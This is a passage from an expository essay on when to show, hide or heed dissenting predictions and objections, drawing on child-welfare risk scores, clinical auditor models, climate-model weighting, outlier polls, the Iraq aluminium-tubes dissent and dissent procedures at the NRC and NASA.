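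Recordings of staff at work give a better idea of how they interpret a score. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child-welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had chosen at random which teams could see a risk score, so workers had one for only some of the reports.

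The program used 460 facts from official records to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. Workers discussed the report and reached a view before looking at the score.

The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle frustrating. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. Another described middling scores as useless. The workers had to decide whether to investigate, and a score near the middle did not clearly support either choice.

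Some of this confusion came from the scale. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal, and scores below 9 meant less than 5%, so a score near the middle meant a chance far below 50%. The screen displayed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the score. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

When the score matched their own view, workers took it as confirmation, and the researchers saw nobody question a score that agreed with the team. When it conflicted, workers usually explained it away. They suspected that the program gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or they pointed to information it could not have, such as a parent's recent divorce. These objections were often reasonable, because the program did not use the new report. But workers who check only the scores they disagree with will miss errors in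 the rest.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two discussions in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards action. Across the sample, the scores had no significant link to the decisions to investigate.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Little changed for children at lower risk.

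Both studies suggest that people act mainly on extreme scores, though Douglas County is one office and its workers knew that researchers were recording them. A score in the middle of a risk scale isn't necessarily a doubtful prediction, because a model can predict with high confidence that a child faces a moderate risk. An institution that responds to these findings by hiding middling scores may therefore hide confident predictions. In Douglas County, it would have hidden information that workers had misread. The county could instead have displayed the percentage more prominently.

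### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

The case for hiding a prediction is stronger when it is likely to be wrong and the user is likely to accept it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. They trained a second model, an *auditor*, to identify which of a first model's predictions were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and hid those from the user.

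The researchers simulated the users. They took real clinicians' decisions from hospital records and used fixed rules to calculate how a model's advice would have changed those decisions. The simulated clinicians always accepted the model's warning about patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted it 20% of the time. They changed their minds only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had predicted.

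The researchers tested the model on two emergency-department tasks at Vanderbilt and at a Boston hospital. At triage, the model predicted death or a rapid transfer to intensive care. At discharge, it predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. The table gives AUROC scores, with the best of three hiding methods in the last column.

| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
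|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 86.8% | 77.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Triage, Boston | 88.1% | 80.4% | 83.7% | 81.1% |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 81.4% | 90.5% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Discharge, Boston | 82.9% | 92.7% | 82.1% | 91.7% |

Hiding some predictions did worse than showing them all in triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, but much better at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model. In Boston, though, the clinicians did better still at discharge with no model. Hiding some predictions beat every alternative only at discharge at Vanderbilt, and its margin over the clinicians alone was less than one point.

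Brown and colleagues also tried an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. On every task, showing all its predictions worked better than hiding some of them.

Part of the benefit at discharge comes from the rules of the simulation. Simulated clinicians obey every warning about an elderly patient, so removing false warnings is bound to improve their decisions. Real clinicians might be more selective. They might also learn that the system hides weak predictions and assume that any they see are right, a risk that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Hiding errors to reduce automation bias could then increase that bias whenever the auditor misses an error.

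The hospital records are an imperfect test too. If a nurse rates a patient as very sick and fast treatment prevents a crisis, the nurse's good judgement looks like a mistake in the records. Brown and colleagues call for a trial with real clinicians and present the simulation as a cheap way to choose what to test. The simulation is reasonable evidence that hiding can help people who trust a poor model too much, but it is no evidence that such people are common.

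### Who loses when a prediction is hidden

An institution that hides predictions below a certain confidence level may hide more of them for some groups than for others, because models tend to be less certain about people who are poorly represented in the data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares withholding a doubtful prediction, called *selective abstention*, with showing it alongside its confidence level, called *selective friction* because it is meant to slow people down.

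Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 800 from people with long credit histories and 200 from recent immigrants. The bank withholds its model's prediction from staff when the model's confidence is below a threshold, which happens for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. Staff must then judge 80 applicants from each group without the model, so immigrants make up half of these cases but only a fifth of all applicants.

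Whether that hurts them depends on the staff. A careful lender might notice that an immigrant has a good repayment record abroad, but a prejudiced or hurried one might refuse the loan, and even a fair one will probably take longer than the model would. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which letting a model abstain widened the gaps in accuracy between groups, and other research in which the effect on fairness was unpredictable. They argue that abstaining could amount to unlawful discrimination in Britain, even though the threshold is the same for everybody.

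Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction because the lender still gets the prediction, along with a warning about how weak it is. But they accept that this can also be discriminatory, since the warnings fall unequally across groups. A lender might ignore the warning and follow the model, or see the low confidence as a reason to distrust the applicant. They also note that people often struggle to interpret confidence scores.

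*Unequal Uncertainty* is a legal and social argument based on hypothetical cases in lending and content moderation, so it identifies risks without measuring them. In the Vanderbilt simulation, hiding some of the realistic model's predictions often led to smaller differences in error rates by race, age and sex than showing them all. This weakens any claim that hiding predictions always harms minorities. The simulation did not test whether hiding a prediction is better than adding a warning, because the simulated clinicians never received a prediction with its confidence attached.

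### Choosing what to show

The best-supported way to show the public uncertainty is to give a central estimate with a numerical range. For official statistics, strong evidence from large samples and a replication in 12 countries shows that this does little damage to trust. The evidence on whether it helps people make better decisions is much weaker, because the experiments asked for opinions. An institution that already has a range can't easily justify replacing it with "there is some uncertainty", which tells people less and reduces trust more.

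Experienced staff with a full file can probably cope with a doubtful score. The greater danger may be that they ignore it or use it only when it agrees with them. The child-welfare transcripts suggest giving staff a plain probability, such as "about 1 in 10 children with this score are removed from home", instead of a position on a scale. This inference is sensible, but it comes from one county, where nobody tested the probability wording.

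Hiding doubtful predictions is most defensible when users are hurried or inexperienced and would otherwise accept a model that performs worse than they do. But the evidence for hiding is the weakest, because it comes from a simulation. A trial could show one group of clinicians every prediction, hide the doubtful ones from a second group, and show a third group the doubtful ones with a warning. Until someone runs such a trial, an institution that hides predictions should at least keep them on file so it can check later whether they were worse.

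## When a dissenting output should be set aside

Many dissenting outputs are wrong because of faulty sensors, bad data or mistakes in code. In the experiment with three debating language models, the outvoted answer was right in only about a quarter of the splits. Checking a warning also takes money and attention, and after a long run of false alarms, staff may stop responding to any.

People can also manufacture doubt to delay action. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and disease look unsettled. A 1969 internal memo at one of them, Brown & Williamson, contained the line "Doubt is our product". A company that funds many studies and publicises only the reassuring ones is itself suppressing evidence, though the result looks like honest disagreement among experts.

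Doubt is often a poor reason to delay. Lewandowsky (2014) shows that greater uncertainty about global warming raises the expected damage if each extra degree does more harm than the last. Suppose damage grows with the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. An even chance of 1°C or 5°C has the same average warming, but the average damage is (1 + 25) ÷ 2, or 13 units.

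### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose a town can spend £1 million on flood barriers that would prevent a loss of £50 million. If the chance of a flood is *p*, the expected loss without barriers is *p* × £50 million. The barriers are worthwhile when this exceeds £1 million, which happens when *p* is above 2%. In general, protection is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss it prevents.

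A town that builds barriers when the risk is exactly 2% will find 49 times out of 50 that it didn't need them, so a high rate of false alarms does not by itself show that a warning system is useless. Cheaper protection is worth building at even lower risks, so doubts about TEPCO's tsunami estimate were a better argument against a seawall than against watertight doors.

Now suppose the town has ten equally weighted models. Nine estimate a 0% chance of a flood and one estimates 60%. Under a majority vote, the town would do nothing. A linear pool gives a 6% chance, which means an expected loss of £3 million, so the town should build.

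The answer may change if the tenth model has a poor record. If it has forecast a 60% chance of a flood 100 times before, the town can replace the 60% with the share of those forecasts that a flood followed.

| Floods after 100 such forecasts | Pooled chance of a flood | Expected loss | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | £3 million | Yes |
| 30 | 3% | £1.5 million | Yes |
| 20 | 2% | £1 million | Makes no difference |
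| 5 | 0.5% | £250,000 | No |

The model can exaggerate badly and still justify the barriers, as long as more than a fifth of its warnings come true.

Few towns will have 100 earlier forecasts to check. Five such warnings with no flood would not be enough to discredit the model, because a model whose warnings come true 45% of the time has a 5% chance of giving five false alarms in a row. The town would need 14 consecutive false alarms to rule out a success rate of 20% at the usual 95% confidence.

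The town should examine the nine reassuring models as closely as the tenth. A forecast of 0% means that a flood is impossible, which no rainfall record can establish. If all nine were trained on the same record, they might count as only one independent forecast. The pooled forecast would then be 30%. Even if the town corrected the tenth model's forecast to 5%, the pooled forecast would be 2.5%, which is still high enough to justify building.

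### The hot climate models

Climate scientists had to decide how much weight to give outlying models after the sixth Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which research groups ran their climate models on the same scenarios. The models differed widely in *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, put the best estimate at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

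Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 18% of the CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and that 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. The IPCC's very likely range leaves only about a 5% chance of a value above 5°C. The hottest models also tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too.

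Earlier IPCC reports mostly averaged the models with equal weight, a practice critics called "model democracy". For its sixth report, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming. It then combined this average with the results of an *emulator*, a much simpler climate model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the equal-weight average, depending on the scenario.

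The IPCC published its assessed projections only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers studying regional rainfall or daily heat extremes still had to use the original models, and many averaged them all. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Climate simulations* that findings of climate change being "worse than we thought" often came from the hot models.

One proposed filter for climate models uses the *transient climate response*, the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. Researchers would keep only models with a response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. This removes about 40% of the models, including any that are too cool, and closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections. Researchers could instead keep every model and compare them at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless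 of when each model reaches it. That works for questions about what a 2°C world would be like, but not about when it will arrive.

The filter can exclude models that are right. A likely range covers about two-thirds of the probability, so by the IPCC's estimate there is up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. Hausfather and his co-authors suggested keeping the hot models and using them separately to study unlikely but severe outcomes. This is sensible, but a planner who reads only the main projection will miss those outcomes, as the town would if it dropped its tenth model.

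Another objection is that a model's global sensitivity may reveal little about its local projections, such as rainfall, and so be a poor reason to discard them. Ranjini Swaminathan and colleagues compared models' projections of the conditions behind floods, droughts and wildfires in many regions. In most cases they found no link with climate sensitivity, according to the Met Office's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models*, and Swaminathan warned that dropping hot models could mean ignoring serious and realistic outcomes. Hausfather's group had already accepted part of this point, giving drought in the North American southwest as an example.

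### Newer evidence on the hot models

New evidence since 2022 has cast doubt on the coolest models too. Satellites measure the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the solar energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the models with trends in incoming and outgoing radiation from 2001 to 2023. Every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range.

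Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that the earlier case against hot models resulted partly from chance timing. They calculate that estimates based on warming up to 2014 were about 0.3°C too low, partly because natural variation had cooled the planet during those years. They propose a transient response of 1.9°C to 2.6°C. This range includes a model with a response of 2.5°C, which the 2022 filter rejects, and excludes one at 1.5°C, which the filter accepts.

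Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its upper limit is partly a judgement, and a more cautious reading of the same data would give 2.3°C. In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) find that models with a moderate equilibrium sensitivity, of 3°C to 5°C, best match the size of the energy imbalance. Most models underestimate how fast the imbalance is growing, and Bimpiri and colleagues can't determine whether natural variation or a fault in the models is responsible.

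Weighting models by performance doesn't always lower the forecast. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) gave more weight to models that fit observations, and its projections were higher than the plain average, whereas the IPCC's were lower. The choice of observations and method evidently matters as much as the decision to use weights.

The plain average of the climate models has warmed about 25% faster than the real planet over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. There is still good reason not to treat all the models equally, but much less reason to keep the 2022 cut-offs unchanged.

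### Two outlying polls

Opinion pollsters also have to decide whether to set aside a dissenting result, but they soon find out whether they were right. On the eve of Britain's general election in May 2015, a poll by Survation put the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, while other polls showed the two parties about level. Survation's chief executive, Damian Lyons Lowe, thought the poll looked wrong and did not publish it.

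The Conservatives won by 36.9% to 30.4%, Business Insider reported. Lyons Lowe (2015) later wrote, "I chickened out of publishing the figures," and said he was sure he would always regret it. He announced that Survation would treat the poll's method, which used telephone interviews, as its "gold standard".

One accurate poll is weak evidence for a method. According to Survation's own review (Survation, 2025), its final telephone poll for the 2024 election overstated Labour's lead by 7.6 points, about as large an error as the other pollsters made in 2015. But its average error across all the parties was only 1.9 points, which placed it fourth among all pollsters.

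Ann Selzer made the opposite decision from Lyons Lowe and published her dissenting result. Her final Iowa poll before the 2024 presidential election put Kamala Harris ahead of Donald Trump by 47% to 44%. Her September poll had shown Trump four points ahead (Fortune, 2024), and an Emerson College poll released the same day as her final one had him ahead by 10 (Semafor). Trump won the state by more than 13 points, so Selzer's final poll missed the margin by about 16.

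Ann Selzer had good grounds for trusting her Iowa result. Her last significant miss in a presidential race had been 20 years earlier, and *Ann Selzer still searching for answers after final Iowa Poll* (Murphy, 2024) reports that more than a month after the vote she had still found no sign of an error in the data. Selzer and Survation's Lyons Lowe each had a surprising result and no known fault in the poll, but only Survation's was right. This suggests that disagreement with other polls is not enough to identify a bad one.

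Publishing a wrong poll can do harm. University of Iowa scholars, writing for the Center for Politics, found that Selzer's poll significantly affected what Iowans expected to happen. But readers could see the competing polls, and some analysts called hers an outlier before the vote. Survation didn't publish its 2015 poll before the election, so nobody outside the company could compare it with other polls.

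### Herding

Pollsters are *herding* when they adjust or withhold results that differ from everyone else's. They have an incentive to do this because a pollster who is wrong alone may lose clients instead of sharing the blame with the others.

Suppose a party's true lead is 4 points, and five pollsters in turn find leads of 0, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The table compares publishing everything with two kinds of herding. In one, pollsters move their result halfway towards the average of the polls already published. In the other, they withhold any result more than 3 points from that average.

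| Pollster | Lead found | Adjusted lead | Outliers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | – |
| 5 | 7 | 4.4 | – |
| Average | 4 | 2.4 | 1 |

When pollsters publish everything, their errors cancel and the average is correct. When they withhold outliers, the public sees only two of the five polls, which agree on a close race, although the other three found a clear lead. The published average depends heavily on which pollsters report first. If the same results had arrived in reverse order, both kinds of herding would have made the average too high.

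Publishing an honest outlier usually does less damage than withholding it. If nine polls are exactly right and one is wrong by 16 points, the average is off by 1.6 points. The benefit of publishing outliers comes over many elections and may not appear in each one. In Iowa, averaging Selzer's poll with Emerson's would have put Trump ahead by 3.5 points, much further from the result than Emerson's figure alone. But readers can give a published outlier less weight or use the median of several polls, which they can't do if the poll is withheld.

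Publishing every poll doesn't correct an error that most pollsters share. The 2015 polls underestimated the Conservative lead by 7 points on average, according to *An assessment of the causes of the errors*. Chance errors would largely have cancelled out across that many polls, so most were probably wrong for similar reasons. Adding Survation's poll, which showed a 6-point Conservative lead, to ten polls showing a tie would have moved the average by only about half a point. Survation's result would have been more useful as a reason to examine how the other pollsters' methods differed.

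Outsiders can sometimes detect herding because chance alone should make polls differ. If two parties are tied on 34% and each poll questions 1,000 randomly chosen people, about a quarter of the polls should show one party ahead by 3 points or more. If far fewer do, pollsters may be copying one another, although the way they weight their samples can also narrow the spread.

### Tests for discarding a prediction

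An institution can more safely discard predictions if it sets the rule for doing so before anyone knows which ones the rule will exclude. *Solar Cycle as a Distinct Line of Evidence* (2023) leaves out seven climate models because their developers had not met the CMIP6 requirement to run the simulated oceans for at least 500 years before measuring the response to carbon dioxide. That rule concerns how the groups ran the models and would apply whatever the models predicted.

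But a rule fixed in advance can still be bad. The pollsters in the example could have agreed beforehand to withhold every result more than 3 points from the average. Institutions also can't foresee some faults, and when they discover one, they have to write a new rule after seeing the output. Hausfather's group proposed their filter when everyone already knew which models were hot. The filter's main protection against bias was that the IPCC had set the range using several other kinds of evidence.

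A poor track record is a better reason to drop a model than a surprising answer, provided the record is long enough and measures the right thing. Selzer's polls had an excellent record until one was wrong. For rare events such as reactor meltdowns, there may be hardly any record. Developers can also adjust a model to match past observations, which, as Gyuleva and colleagues point out, makes those observations much less useful for telling good models from bad ones.

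The institution should also treat convenient and inconvenient outliers alike. Nicola Scafetta's *Advanced testing of low, medium and high ECS CMIP6 GCM simulations* (2022) declared every model with a climate sensitivity above 3°C unfit for prediction. In its test, the most sensitive models disagreed with observed warming across 81% of the Earth's surface. The least sensitive disagreed across 60%, but the paper did not call them unfit. RealClimate (2022) objected that the test ignored uncertainty in the observations and used only each model's average instead of its individual runs. Three years later, Myhre's satellite test rejected nearly the same models that Scafetta had not ruled out.

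Institutions should also check outliers equally, which Anthropic failed to do when it followed up only the high-risk answers in its staff survey. But they need not act equally readily on every outlier. The town should act on a 3% chance of a flood, because a missed flood costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary barrier. It should weigh those costs when deciding what to do, but they are a poor reason to change its estimate of how likely the flood is.

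Finally, someone should be able to reopen the decision. The IPCC published the data and instructions needed to reproduce its assessed warming, and Hausfather's group released the sensitivity values and the screening behind their filter. A researcher who prefers the newer range can apply it and see which excluded models it would readmit. A record is much less useful when the decision can't be reversed. Survation kept its 2015 figures but released them after the election, when voters could no longer take them into account.

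## Procedures that carry a dissent to the decision-maker

A dissent can change a decision only if it reaches the decision-makers while they can still act on it. Some institutions have written procedures for this that set out who may object, who must answer and who sees the result. When American intelligence agencies disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, they used an existing process to record the dissent in the secret version of their assessment, but officials removed much of it from the public version.

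### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely rocket casings.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sets out the Energy Department's good reasons for doubting that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy, diameter and length for its 81-millimetre rockets since at least 1989. The tubes' walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors, and the tubes were about half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested before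 the 1991 Gulf War. The department called their use in a centrifuge "credible but unlikely".

Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding to its technical case. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read or answer them.

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement on a subject. Such estimates normally take months, but the agencies finished this one in three weeks. In the summary, they wrote that "most agencies" saw Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes and other equipment as compelling evidence of a revived enrichment programme. One sentence in brackets recorded the Energy Department's view that the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau went further,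 arguing in a separate box that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme.

The phrase "most agencies" described a vote of four to two. But two agencies in the majority specialised in collecting intercepted messages and satellite images, and did not analyse evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that did analyse all kinds of evidence were split evenly, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and the Departments of Energy and State on the other.

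### What the public paper left out

On 4 October 2002, three days after the secret estimate, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified paper on the same subject.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Iraqi nuclear weapon within the decade | Refers readers to the State Department's alternative view | No alternative view |
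| Drones for spreading biological agents | Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" believe it |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has" them | Iraq has them |

The dissent about the tubes therefore remained, but it was attributed only to "some", so readers could not tell that these included the government's own nuclear experts. The Air Force's dissent was omitted entirely, although its intelligence staff had the main responsibility for analysing drones.

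Officials gave the committee two explanations. The officer in charge of the public paper had told his staff to avoid "we", because he didn't know which part of the government would appear as its author. But a similar paper from 1998 had used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Officials also said they never revealed disagreements between agencies in public, because Iraq might learn which cover story would be believable. This is a serious concern, but the public paper already mentioned that the tubes might be for conventional weapons, so naming the Energy Department would have given Iraq little more help.

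The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, but it concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented those judgements to the public. American inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no revived nuclear programme.

Even the secret estimate understated the disagreement. One State Department analyst told the committee that he had also doubted the judgement about drones, and he blamed the speed of the process for his not joining the Air Force's footnote. Later papers could also omit a dissent. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the CIA left the State Department's doubts about an alleged uranium deal out of its December 2002 analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration.

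### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has a general rule for expressing doubt and disagreement, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive dates from 2007. ODNI revised it in January 2015 and approved it again in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), requires analysts to separate two kinds of doubt. *Likelihood* is the chance that something is true or will happen. Analysts express it using a fixed list of terms, in which "unlikely" means 20–45% and "likely" means 55–80%. *Confidence* describes how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quality and quantity of sources.

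Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that a factory makes missile parts. If satellite images, intercepted messages and a former worker all support this, they might have high confidence in the estimate. If the estimate rests on one informant whose reliability nobody has tested, they should have low confidence in it. The likelihood is still 70%, but low confidence means that new evidence could raise or lower it a lot. A minister who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably false" would wrongly conclude that the chance is below 50%.

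Ellsberg's two urns differ in the same way, since only one of the two 50% estimates changes as the player draws balls. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to prevent confusion between the two.

Analysts must also explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in what they know. They must assess plausible alternatives and should name developments that would change their minds. When two agencies disagree significantly, they should consider the difference fully and report it to their "customers", the officials who use the intelligence.

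Under these rules, the CIA would have found it harder to leave the Energy Department's case unanswered in paper after paper. But the directive does not require analysts to name the dissenting agency, and it has no specific rule about what a public summary must keep, so an agency could follow it in a secret assessment and still publish something like the paper of October 2002.

An analyst who believes that colleagues have broken the standards first uses their own agency's complaints procedure. If that fails, or if they doubt it will protect their identity, they can go to an ombuds at ODNI, who handles such complaints in confidence. The ombuds can counsel, arbitrate or open an inquiry, but reports to one of ODNI's own deputy directors. Confidentiality ends if the complaint reveals serious misconduct or a breach of the law.

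### Objecting at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had to withdraw its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary in 1979, gives individual employees a more direct way to dissent. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to approve it and so start the *non-concurrence process*. An employee or contractor who disagrees with a position the agency has adopted can file a *differing professional opinion*.

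The NRC (2023) sets out the second procedure in a management directive. Employees should first discuss the matter with their supervisor. If that doesn't settle it, they file a form, and the Office of Enforcement assigns the case to a senior manager. That manager, the enforcement staff and the filer together arrange a review panel of employees who know the subject. After the panel reports its conclusions, the manager makes a decision and must give the filer written reasons for it.

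A filer who rejects the decision can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The manager must then write a statement defending the decision on the disputed points. The directive bans reprisals by managers or colleagues, and filers keep their right to go to the inspector general or Congress. The agency keeps the case file and publishes the main records if the filer asks and a review finds nothing that must stay confidential.

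This procedure corrects several faults seen at NASA before the loss of Columbia. The dissenter writes the objection, so no manager can shorten it to a remark about "a lot of uncertainty", and a named person has to reply. But the decision-makers all work for the agency whose position is in dispute, and they don't have to accept the panel's advice.

The procedure was also slow. The NRC's target for deciding a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, or about six months, and decisions often took longer. In March 2026 the agency cut the target to 11 to 21 business days, as Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports. The new target for non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, is 11 to 15. Staff who handle a case will now work on nothing else until they finish, and will check whether the NRC has already answered the same objection.

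The NRC also introduced a screening tool that ranks each objection by its importance to safety, so that serious cases get more attention. Mike King, the executive director for operations, argued that the agency should not spend years on an unimportant issue. Congress had asked for this kind of change, and a presidential order had called for a more efficient NRC.

A quick answer is valuable when a decision is due soon, and six months is a long time to leave a safety concern open. The risk is that the people screening a concern may disagree with the dissenters about how serious it is. NASA's managers did not think foam was a serious danger, so they would probably have ranked the engineers' concern low. King said the reviews would be just as thorough, but the evidence so far is two trial cases, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. They show that staff can meet the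 deadline, but they are little evidence of the quality of the answers.

### NASA's joint document

NASA's procedure relies less on a separate panel. Under project rules revised in 2021, a team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or register a *formal dissent*. If the member formally dissents, the two sides write a single document setting out the facts they agree on, their conflicting positions and the reasons for each. They present it together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can take the matter higher, up to the head of NASA.

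Unlike two separate memos, a jointly written document shows a manager which facts are in dispute and prevents either side from describing the other's argument unfairly. But the dissenter has to work with the people they are contradicting, who may have influence over their career.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed the NRC's procedures and compared them with those of NASA and three other organisations. NASA let staff file a dissent anonymously, had an ombudsman, and separated authority over technical questions from programme management. A safety engineer's objection could therefore go to someone who was not responsible for the launch date. NASA measured how well its procedure worked only through questions in staff surveys.

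### Who files, and what happens to them

The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff use its formal procedures about ten times or fewer. That could mean that colleagues settle most disagreements informally, as the agency wants, or that people are afraid to file.

Surveys suggest that some NRC employees were afraid to use the procedures. In 2015 about 62% were willing to use them and about 15% were not, according to the study of reprisals in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Of the unwilling, 82%, or about one in eight employees overall, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of staff thought that filing would harm a person's career, and half did not know. The general climate had improved, though, with the share of staff who felt safe speaking up rising from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

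People who did file dissents gave sharply conflicting accounts. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had raised formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. The same year, the NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed a differing professional opinion and still worked there. All nine who replied felt that managers had heard their views, and eight were satisfied with the review panel.

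The more favourable survey left out people who had resigned or been dismissed, the group most likely to have had a bad experience. Its question was also easier to answer favourably, since a manager can hear an objection without fully considering it. But people with a grievance may be more eager to answer a survey about retaliation.

Performance ratings provide a partial check. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not prove that filing was the cause. Comparing them with similar employees who had not filed would help, but there are so few cases a year that the result might never be clear. In the 2018 release, the NRC blacked out its newer figures on filers' experiences to protect their identities. That motive is reasonable for such a small group, but the redaction leaves potential filers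 without the evidence they would most like to see.

### How a channel becomes a formality

It is harder to find out whether these procedures change decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the American watchdog group POGO, examined dissent channels at six federal agencies, including the NRC. Many employees called them a waste of time, and POGO found few public examples of a dissent leading an agency to change or seriously reconsider a policy. Public examples probably undercount successes, because a manager who accepts an objection has no reason to announce it.

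The people Harrison interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC should keep its procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. A written reply can also expose a weak argument, and a published dissent can help someone who reopens the question years later. But if an agency counts its procedure as a success whatever the outcome, it may not notice when managers have stopped taking objections seriously.

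Harrison points out that the number of filings is a poor measure because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. An agency could instead publish how many objections changed a decision, how many changed the reasons given for it, and how many turned out to be right. The first figure is unlikely to be high, since most dissents are wrong, but if it stayed at zero for many years, that would be a reason to examine who was making the decisions. Harrison recommended making the results of all cases more visible, and noted that staff survey results at the US Food and Drug Administration had improved after the agency did so.

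### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

An institution that rarely hears dissent can assign people to provide it. A *devil's advocate* is a person assigned to argue against the majority, and a *red team* is a group assigned to look for flaws in a plan or attack a system. Because objecting is their job, they don't have to risk their careers to do it.

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Groups in which one member sincerely disagreed produced more and better ideas than groups in which someone played devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate believed the arguments. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held. One explanation is that a sincere dissenter makes others wonder whether they are wrong, whereas people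 can dismiss someone playing a part.

In a 2002 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 201 employees and managers work in groups of three on a business decision. Groups usually looked for information that supported the option they already preferred. Including a member who really preferred a different option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

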